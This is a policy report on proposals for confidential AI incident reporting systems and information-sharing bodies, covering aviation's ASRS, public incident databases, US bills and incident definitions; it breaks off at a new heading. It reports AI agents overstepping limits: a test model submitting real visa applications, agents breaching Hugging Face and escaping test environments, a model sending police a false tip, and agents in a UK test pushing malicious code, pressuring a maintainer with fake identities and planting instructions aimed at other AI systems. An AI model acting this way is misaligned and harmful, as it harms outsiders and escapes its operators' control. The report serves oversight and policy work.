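# Proposals for confidential AI incident reporting systems and information-sharing bodies

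## What confidential incident reporting is and why it is proposed for AI

In confidential incident reporting, people who have seen something go wrong tell a trusted outside organisation, which shares the lesson without revealing who reported it. Aviation in the United States has had such a system since 1976. Think tanks, governments and some companies have proposed similar channels for artificial intelligence, and a few have begun to build them. The people who know most about an AI failure are usually staff at the company that built or ran the system, and they often have reasons to keep quiet. Public records of AI failures draw mostly on news coverage, so they tend to miss events that no journalist hears about.

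The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though other bodies define it differently. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a condition of a system that could contribute to an incident, whether or not anything has happened yet. The custodian is the organisation that receives, stores and analyses reports. A report is confidential if only the custodian knows who wrote it, and anonymous if even the custodian does not know. De-identification means removing details that would identify the reporter or the organisation involved before sharing a report.

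### Why failures stay out of sight

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself told the government about the incident, and if it had not disclosed what happened, the press would probably not have found out.

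A more serious case came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. An incident can go unreported because a company keeps it private or because the company never notices it. A reporting channel cannot collect incidents that a company doesn't know about, but one firm's account can prompt others to look for them, which seems to be roughly what happened here.

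*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the public learned of these recent cases from the AI firms, the companies they had breached, government evaluators and independent researchers. None of the cases became public through official reporting rules. Companies now decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

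Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals do not report incidents. Uncertainty about legal liability deters both individuals and companies. There is less direct evidence from AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", but a few anonymous accounts in a campaign document are weak evidence of how common the fear is. OpenAI (2026) has since published its policy protecting employees who raise concerns, though staff may not trust it. Whistleblowing also differs from incident reporting because it mostly concerns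 breaches of law or policy, while an incident report may describe a failure in which nobody broke a rule.

### What the public databases catch

Anyone can submit entries to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, and the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which began in June 2019. Most submissions are media reports, which editors check before publishing. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) focuses on weaknesses in AI systems that could cause incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) class the AIID and AIAAIC as citizen reporting, which they consider invaluable but insufficient. Among other problems, they say the two classify harm differently, which makes it hard for researchers to compare entries. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models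 to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material, and takes no submissions.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It also describes six filters that an event must pass to enter such a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The biases at each filter multiply. If, for illustration, half the events reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database.

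The incidents that reach AI incident databases are not a representative sample. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral is easily recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents against companies' risk disclosures, lists a bias towards large English-speaking firms among its limitations. Technical failures are also underrepresented. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, argues that news coverage favours novel, emotive and deadly incidents, and that a report may take months to enter a database. The AIID also relies on a small group of contributors. 123 named people supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they came across.

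Incident counts depend on how willing people are to report, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm, so a rising count does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases. Public excitement about AI inflates the count, while growing familiarity lowers it by making each failure less newsworthy. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much larger.

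The databases are weakest on near misses. The AIID's definition includes events that almost caused harm, but a near miss inside a company has no victim to complain and rarely produces an article. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and under 1% had caused major harm, so a record of only harmful events would have left out most of them. Mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A confidential channel addresses this gap and one of the six filters, the step from a record to a person willing to report it. It helps much less with diffuse harms that nobody has recognised as AI failures.

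### The aviation precedent

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company but had no way to tell other airlines (NASA 2021). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed, starting work on 15 April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, while NASA runs it and guarantees confidentiality. FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes NASA as a research organisation with no regulatory or enforcement role. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report voluntarily. They had submitted 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year.

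According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine it with other reports of the same event and may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, which an anonymous system could not do. If the report describes a current danger, such as a faulty navigation aid, they send a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it, since ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself. NASA then removes all identifying data, returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, and destroys the original. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report to NASA within 10 days of a violation or of learning about it, and the strip is their proof that they did. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found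 the person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may still record a violation but, with certain exceptions, may not use the report itself in enforcement.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete hard and guard technical details, and their products cause harm across many industries at once. A version of ASRS for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of some 800 railway companies, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. ASRS also does not solve the counting problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a public register of failures by AI agents, cites NASA's warning that ASRS reports cannot establish how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. The reports do show how things go wrong, early enough to be useful,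 and for AI that would be a good deal more than news-based databases can offer.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim describe two goals that reporting systems can serve: learning and accountability. Learning means preventing future harm by getting people to change products and procedures in response to incidents. Accountability means holding someone responsible for past harm, through penalties or compulsory corrections, and so deterring future carelessness. One system could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim find that few do, because the goals tend to call for opposite designs.

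A company has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to a regulator that fines companies for mistakes, and if it stays silent, the regulator can neither learn from those mistakes nor penalize them. Reporting systems meant for learning work better when the body that holds the reports cannot punish anyone and removes names early. Accountability requires a body with enforcement powers that keeps the names, because investigators can hardly follow up an anonymous report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government wanting both might have to set up several systems with one goal each. US aviation already has separate systems, with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) operating alongside compulsory accident reporting and a public hotline to the regulator.

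The most natural objection to confidential reporting for AI is that it lets companies avoid accountability, which is a serious concern where the confidential channel is the only one. Accountability systems can reduce harm. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. A confidential channel would not have that effect and should not replace the systems that do. Even ASRS offers less protection than its reputation suggests, since its waiver of penalties excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

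### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of any reporting system into seven dimensions. One of these, the level of risk materialisation, is how close an event came to harm. It runs from a hazard, through a hazardous situation and a near miss, to a harm event. They define a hazard more narrowly than the OECD does, as a condition or capability inside the system, such as a model's ability to write working malware. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation once the system meets an environment where it could do damage, for instance when the developer releases the model. In this report, hazards and hazardous situations both count as flaws. The table places ASRS and the AIID on each dimension.

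| Dimension | Options | ASRS | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning, plus public awareness |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Aviation personnel, to a non-regulating agency | Anyone, to a private organisation |
| Incident type | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Broad, including rights |
| Risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Unsafe occurrences and hazardous situations | Harm and near-harm events, mostly those in the news |
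| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then de-identified | Named or anonymous submitters |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts to those who can act; de-identified public records | Public disclosure |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the AI Incident Database (AIID) are both voluntary, aim at learning and publish reports, but their reports come from different kinds of people. An ASRS reporter was usually there, often made the mistake, and can explain what the crew believed at the time, whereas an AIID submitter has usually only read about the event. Protecting the AIID submitter's name therefore does little, because someone else has something to lose. Wei and Heim add that the public databases often lack the information that learning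 requires, and that industry and government have not adopted them.

Many early proposals were incomplete. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting, gathered in 2023 and 2024, and found that only three covered all seven dimensions. Reporter anonymity was the most neglected, as 21 of the 30 articles did not mention it. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory.

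### Reporting, sharing and compulsion

Reporting systems and information-sharing bodies serve different purposes, although writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably. In a reporting system, information passes one way, through a formal procedure, from someone who knows about an event to a custodian with some responsibility for oversight. In a sharing body, members of roughly equal standing exchange information with one another, sometimes quite informally. Public disclosure differs from both because one source releases information to everyone. In cybersecurity, the usual sharing body is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector exchange security information.

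Suppose a developer finds its agents escaping a test environment through a badly configured tool. In a reporting system, it would tell the custodian, which might recognise the pattern from two other reports and warn everyone without naming anyone. In a sharing body, it would tell its fellow members and expect to hear about their escapes in return. Sharing is probably faster, but non-members may learn nothing. Wei and Heim admit that the boundaries are not always clear in practice, and ASRS itself holds monthly teleconferences with the FAA and others about its alerts.

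Reporting systems can also be mandatory or voluntary. A mandatory system penalises those who fail to report, while a voluntary one relies on incentives such as legal protection or access to what others have learned. Mandates generally apply to severe harms, which regulators most want to know about and which are easiest to define. Voluntary channels suit near misses and flaws, which are too numerous and too loosely defined for a legal duty to capture well. Dixon and Frase want both systems for AI, along with citizen reporting. A mandate can leave out some incidents. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

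## Blueprints for a national AI incident reporting body

Since 2024, think tanks, researchers and members of the US Congress have published about ten designs for a national AI incident reporting system. Most would send reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The designs differ on whether reporting is mandatory, what happens to the reports, and how well the law would protect people and companies that report. A House committee has approved two of the congressional bills.

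### A voluntary hub at NIST

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, June 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could use it to report AI failures, accidents and security breaches to the federal government. The hub would start with the OECD's definitions and accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. A developer could therefore report that its model was good at designing biological weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, because each compulsory question adds work and raises the fear of a leak.

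The memo recommends NIST as custodian because it works closely with companies without regulating them and already runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its experts analyse known software weaknesses. The cybersecurity agency CISA is the fallback. Croxton and colleagues saw no reason to think that CISA had the expertise to handle algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological threats.

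Reporters could give their names to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else. The public would see some of the data, often in less detail than the government. Employees would need legal protection from retaliation, and the memo cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden employers to prevent or punish disclosures to the government. Contributors who let a redacted version of their report circulate would get fuller or earlier access to other people's reports in return.

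The design is weakest in how it handles reports once they arrive. Staff could follow up credible threats and alert senior officials at the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. They might also share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which bring cases against companies. The memo asks only that the government take "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward voluntarily, whereas pilots who report to ASRS have much firmer protection from enforcement.

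Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. The lower figure comes from the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute. For the upper figure, they cite in a footnote the $73.9 million 2024 budget of a mandatory programme for reporting cyber incidents, but they do not explain how they got from that budget to $25 million. A voluntary programme should cost less because it has no rules to write and enforce, but the range is little more than an informed guess. Congress would have to provide the money. A statute would give the hub a more secure future than the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, which depend on the continued support of the organisations behind them.

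Robusto, who co-wrote the memo, revised the idea in January 2025 in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The paper keeps the hub's name, its voluntary basis, the OECD definitions and the option of confidentiality. It adds nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images to the list of harms and explicitly invites reports from people whom AI systems have harmed. It puts more weight on legislation, on the grounds that only a statute can strictly guarantee reporters confidentiality. It drops the cost estimate, the reward of better access to data and any mention of sharing reports with prosecutors.

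The memo contains no rule that would keep reports from prosecutors, though leaving prosecutors out of the design makes it look safer for companies. In one of the memo's examples, a tenant-screening company accused of discriminating against some Black and Hispanic applicants agreed to pay over $2 million and change its system. A company in that position would seem to have little reason to volunteer a report to a hub that could not promise to keep it out of a lawsuit.

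### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting together

Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in March 2024, Dixon and Frase worried that companies would leave too much out if they could choose what to report. They want the government to require reports of some incidents and invite reports of others, with a separate channel for the public. All three kinds of reporting would operate within a "federated framework", in which one authority sets minimum requirements and each agency adapts them to its own field. A medical regulator and a transport regulator could then ask different questions while recording the same core facts.

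This part of the design responds to a failure in American health care. States adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to compile national figures or spot trends. Cybersecurity rules are more precise. Banks must notify their federal regulator of a cyber incident within 36 hours, and federally insured credit unions must do so within 72.

Dixon and Frase leave it to a later assessment to decide which companies must report AI incidents and what types and scale of harm they must report, to keep the duty proportionate. The voluntary channel would take reports of incidents outside the mandate, including new kinds of failure that appear only once people use a system in conditions its developers never tested. Members of the public could report harm they had experienced themselves, through a channel designed in consultation with the groups that biased systems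 harm most. Frase sits on the board of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database, so she knows the strengths and limits of citizen reporting first-hand. Dixon and Frase covered what a report should contain in a sequel published in January 2025.

The most ambitious element is an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the root causes of crashes and recommends changes. Developers would have to build their systems to help investigators. Dixon and Frase suggest something like a flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data and surroundings at the moment of failure. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets and security, and want policymakers to address these concerns early. The hub proposal has no equivalent. Hub staff could ask a company follow-up questions,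 but nothing in the memo would require the company to answer.

The recommendations are much vaguer about the institution itself. They call for an independent recipient, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. They include no budget and no rule for protecting a reporter's identity. Dixon and Frase also want the investigators both to find causes and to hold companies accountable, but Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both goals. Keeping the investigators separate from the voluntary channel would help, provided the investigators did not use voluntary reports as evidence.

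### Designs built around what governments miss

In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane argued that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some regulators would receive reports from their own sectors, but they would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. The department could also miss harm from AI companions and therapists, misuse by criminals or propagandists, and failures in public services, such as a system that wrongly cut off someone's benefits.

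Shaffer Shane's plan begins with the government's own use of AI. Public bodies would report their incidents, perhaps through an extension of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an existing scheme for disclosing how they use algorithms. The department would also ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build up the staff to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This order is sensible because ministers can presumably tell their own departments to report without a new law, and the government would learn how to run a system before asking anything of companies. But the first reports would reveal little about failures inside the frontier developers.

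*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory by law from the start, though only for national security threats from AI systems already in use. It argues that frontier AI development is a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power, aviation and biological research that others could turn into weapons, and it models its design on practices in those sectors. The argument depends mostly on this comparison. Few people would let a nuclear plant decide whether to report a leak, and anyone who thinks frontier AI is similarly dangerous will find a purely voluntary system odd.

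### The voluntary bills in Congress

Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in May 2024, shortly before the hub proposal. It would have given NIST, working with CISA, a year to create a public database of AI safety and security incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could have contributed voluntarily. The bill broadly defined a safety incident as any event that increased the risk of physical or psychological harm from an AI system, which, read literally, might include the release of a new model. NIST would have decided which reports described a serious enough risk to include, giving priority to those involving critical infrastructure, potential catastrophes or widely used systems. LegiScan's *US SB4230* lists no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the bill lapsed when that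 Congress ended.

Warner introduced a successor, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, in July 2026. The American Institute of Physics' page tracking the bill lists no co-sponsors. The bill keeps the voluntary database but narrows the definition of a safety incident. An event must now "materially" increase the risk, and the definition no longer mentions psychological harm. NIST would have 180 days to publish examples of what "materially" means. The bill also exempts submissions from public-records laws and preserves trade-secret protection for their contents. NIST would have to consult the developer involved before publishing anything about a safety incident.

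These changes would reassure a company that feared journalists or competitors, but would do less for one that feared a regulator, because neither of Warner's bills stops an agency or a court from using a report against the company that sent it. Both bills also promise confidentiality to "any affected party" without defining the phrase. It presumably covers victims, but it is much less clear whether it covers the engineer who reported the problem.

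The 2026 bill would also give NIST a role in enforcement, which fits badly with receiving confidential reports. Croxton and colleagues had recommended NIST largely because companies did not see it as an enforcer. Under the bill, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before releasing it. If a developer failed to do so, NIST's director would notify the Attorney General, and fines would start at $100,000 a day.

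In the House, Representative Deborah Ross introduced a more cautious bill with Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). It would have directed NIST to adapt the National Vulnerability Database to cover weaknesses in AI systems. For incidents, it required only a study. NIST would have brought together companies, academics and others to consider whether voluntary tracking was useful and worth the cost, then reported to Congress within three years. All of this depended on congressional funding, and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers. The House Science Committee approved it five days after its introduction, but AIP's page on the bill lists no later action. In April 2026, Ross's office announced that Obernolte and Ted Lieu had included the measure in the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bills.

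Ross's newer bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create a reporting system. Under the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the version the committee adopted, NIST would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intends or suffers harm. A developer could therefore report that its model tended to operate outside its test environments before it had damaged anything. NIST could run the database itself or pass it to a university, another research institution or a group of them. None of the other bills would allow a custodian outside government.

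The House Science Committee approved the bill without a vote against it, probably because it imposes no duties on companies. The bill also does little to encourage them to report. It has no clause on confidentiality, legal liability or retaliation, and merely asks NIST to consider norms for disclosure. Only the general exemptions in public-records law could keep reports held by NIST confidential. For incidents, as distinct from flaws, the bill proposes consultation and a report within three years, so a system for collecting incident reports would need further action after that.

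### A mandatory alternative

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report certain events to the Secretary within seven days of learning of them or reasonably believing they had occurred. These events include attempts by a model to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and the discovery that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Developers would not have to report behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, as long as the model is not in public use and would be unlikely to do something similar if it were.

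Near misses are also reportable, but only if luck prevented serious harm. The near-miss clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped a disaster, although a model's attempt to evade control would be reportable under another clause whether or not it succeeded. Excluding disasters stopped by safeguards reduces paperwork but also loses some of the evidence about which safeguards work.

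A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. People could still sue over the underlying event if they obtained their evidence independently. Reports would not be completely secret, since the Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about them, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing.

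Moran's bill therefore offers much better legal protection than the voluntary bills, even though the voluntary bills need it more. A company facing a $2 million penalty already has a reason to report, while a voluntary database depends on companies feeling safe enough to contribute. Warner and Ross could adopt Moran's limits on the use of reports and still keep reporting voluntary.

### The White House process

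The executive branch has started building a process while these bills are pending. In May 2026, two NIST officials were still mapping out the issues in a presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). They cited the government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI failures to existing incident response plans. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials.

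The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers can share both kinds of event with the three agencies. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

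This is much narrower than the hub, which would also take reports of discrimination and of financial harm from automated trading. It involves the NSA and the Department of War, whereas Croxton and colleagues wanted a civilian standards agency in charge. That may suit reports of escaping agents, but it would not give people a new place to report that an algorithm had unfairly rejected their loan application.

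### Is voluntary reporting enough?

The table compares the main designs. Among the American ones, only the hub has a cost estimate, and none of the bills sets a budget for its reporting system.

| Design | Custodian | Reporters | Scope | Confidentiality | Powers | Legal basis and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxton and colleagues, 2024 | Probably NIST | Anyone, voluntarily | OECD incidents and hazards | Name known only to staff, if the reporter wishes | Follow-up and sharing with agencies | Needs a statute; $10–25 million a year |
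| Robusto, 2025 | NIST | Anyone, voluntarily | OECD incidents and hazards | As above, with guarantees in law | Analysis to inform standards | Needs a statute |
| Dixon and Frase, 2024 | Independent body, not named | Companies under a duty; others by choice | For policymakers to define | Left open | Independent investigations | Needs legislation |
| Shaffer Shane, 2024 | UK technology department | Public bodies first | Most urgent gaps first | Public-sector reports possibly public | Monitoring and investigation | Recommendation to government |
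| Warner and Tillis, 2024 | NIST, with CISA | Organisations and academics, voluntarily | Safety and security incidents | Anonymised public entries | Decides what to publish | Lapsed |
| Warner, 2026 | NIST, with CISA | Organisations and academics, voluntarily | Events that materially raise risk | Also exempt from public-records laws | Decides what to publish, after consultation | Introduced |
| Ross, 2024 | None yet | None yet | Study of substantial incidents | For the study to consider | None new | Lapsed; revived in a 2026 package |
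| Ross, 2026 | NIST or a research institution | Open, voluntary | Flaws; incidents only studied | No specific clause | Collection and tracking | Approved by committee |
| Moran, 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Designated developers, under a duty | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, some near misses | Barred from most lawsuits and enforcement | Subpoenas, investigations, penalties | Introduced |

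The main disagreement is over whether a voluntary system can work alone. Croxton and colleagues think companies would use one because reporting builds public trust and earns goodwill from enforcement agencies, and because the hub would protect confidentiality. They add that employees at OpenAI and Google have already spoken up when they thought their employer was acting unsafely. Those cases support a channel for individuals but give little reason to expect companies to report on themselves.

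Dixon and Frase respond by pointing to American health care, where voluntary systems received few reports and missed incidents. They also cite evidence that places with mandatory reporting had higher reporting rates, a better safety culture and significantly fewer harmful events. These are correlations, and hospitals that already took safety seriously may have found a mandate easier to accept. Aviation's voluntary system, ASRS, attracts plenty of reports, but it offers a waiver of penalties that no voluntary AI bill matches, and aviation also has compulsory reporting. ASRS shows that a voluntary channel can work well as part of a larger system, which is roughly what Dixon and Frase propose.

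The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case for making some reporting mandatory. If an AI company doesn't report how its agents escaped, there may be nobody else who can explain what happened, whereas a confusing airport approach that one pilot doesn't report will probably be reported soon by another crew.

It would be reasonable to require reports of the worst events and make the rest voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one supporter of a federal database, Jeanmarie, who would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The article also describes an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check the price.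 Threatening a company with a $2 million penalty for not reporting that would be absurd. Dixon and Frase suggest that adding a voluntary channel might also reduce opposition to the mandate.

Even a strict mandate would depend on companies noticing their own incidents. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months. Moran's seven-day reporting period would have started only once Anthropic knew or reasonably believed that something reportable had happened, so nearly all of that delay would have been legal.

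## Which events should be reported

Moran's seven-day period would begin only once a developer knew that a reportable event had happened, so when it starts depends on how "reportable" is defined. The main definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm and whether the AI system must be the source of the problem or its target.

### The main definitions

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the OECD's definition in full. It covers four kinds of harm that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system may cause, directly or indirectly:

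- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard only has to be something that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and both incidents and hazards can be a "circumstance" as well as a single event. Both definitions are broad because they include the word "use". If a fraudster clones a woman's voice with AI and uses it to empty her mother's bank account, that is an incident, even though the software worked as its developer intended. If the bank blocks the transfer, it is only a hazard because the harm didn't happen.

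Wei and Heim would call the blocked transfer an incident too, because their working definition covers near misses as well as harm events. They admit that a reporting system could not use the definition as it stands. A developer with 50 near misses and no harm events would have 50 incidents under their definition and none under the OECD's.

Raunak and Cihon quote CISA's definition as a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. An event qualifies if it "actually or imminently" endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. Imminent danger is enough, so an event can qualify even if nobody is harmed. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes testers who attack a model with its owner's permission.

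CISA's definition covers only incidents that endanger the AI system itself or something closely tied to it. It includes stealing a model's weights or poisoning its training data, but not a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, because the chatbot's security is intact. Raunak and Cihon therefore propose a second category, AI-induced incidents, for harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Their examples include criminals using a model to help create a bioweapon and models inventing facts. They suggest that the government might limit this category to harms to national security and public safety, which would exclude most cases of discrimination.

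### Safety, security and rights

These definitions build on an older division between safety and security. Wei and Heim explain that safety measures protect people from the AI system, while security measures protect the system from people. Rights incidents are a third type, in which a system violates civil liberties or human rights, for instance by discriminating against applicants for housing.

There are practical reasons to treat security, safety and rights incidents differently. A company can often patch a security weakness, but unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove. Publishing the details of a security weakness may help attackers, whereas other developers need to hear about safety hazards to learn from them. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim examined in other industries do not accept both safety and rights incidents. Wei and Heim suggest this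 is partly because, until recently, mainly people violated rights, not machines.

One event can be a security incident, a rights violation and a safety incident. Suppose an attacker tampers with the AI system that a hospital uses to decide which patients to see first. The tampering is a security incident. If the altered system moves patients from one ethnic group down the queue, it also violates their rights, and if one of them dies while waiting, the event is also a safety incident. If each type had a separate reporting channel, the three organizations receiving the reports might each learn only part of what happened.

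It seems unreasonable to ask a nurse to work out which category an event falls into before she reports what she saw. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from pollution to railway accidents and passes each to the right agency.

### A British test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but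 the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public use. It found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects.

On those findings, the event was not an OECD incident, unless one stretches the definition to count deceiving a volunteer as harm to a community. On a generous reading, it was an OECD hazard. An attempt that has already failed can no longer lead to harm, so the label makes sense only if one asks what might have happened or what might happen next time. Wei and Heim's term "near miss" fits much better, since AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

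CISA's definition fits badly, because the AI was the attacker and the software project was not an AI system. The agent also planted instructions meant to mislead other AI systems, which might qualify if one of those systems had been about to act on them. Raunak and Cihon's category of AI-induced incidents does not cover the attack, because it requires harm. An AI agent that attacked strangers on the internet therefore nearly falls outside both of their categories. The definition of a control incident that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October fits better, because it covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Even so, someone could argue that it does not apply, because AISI had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

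AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. None of the definitions depends on what the agent understood, which is sensible because the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

Several parties knew part of what had happened. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had seen suspicious code but presumably could not tell that it came from a government test. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and OpenAI published a statement about its own model's part. Only AISI had the full record, but it neither developed the models nor offered them to the public. A law like Moran's, which puts the reporting duty on designated developers, would have depended on what AISI told Anthropic.

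### An OpenAI agent that got online

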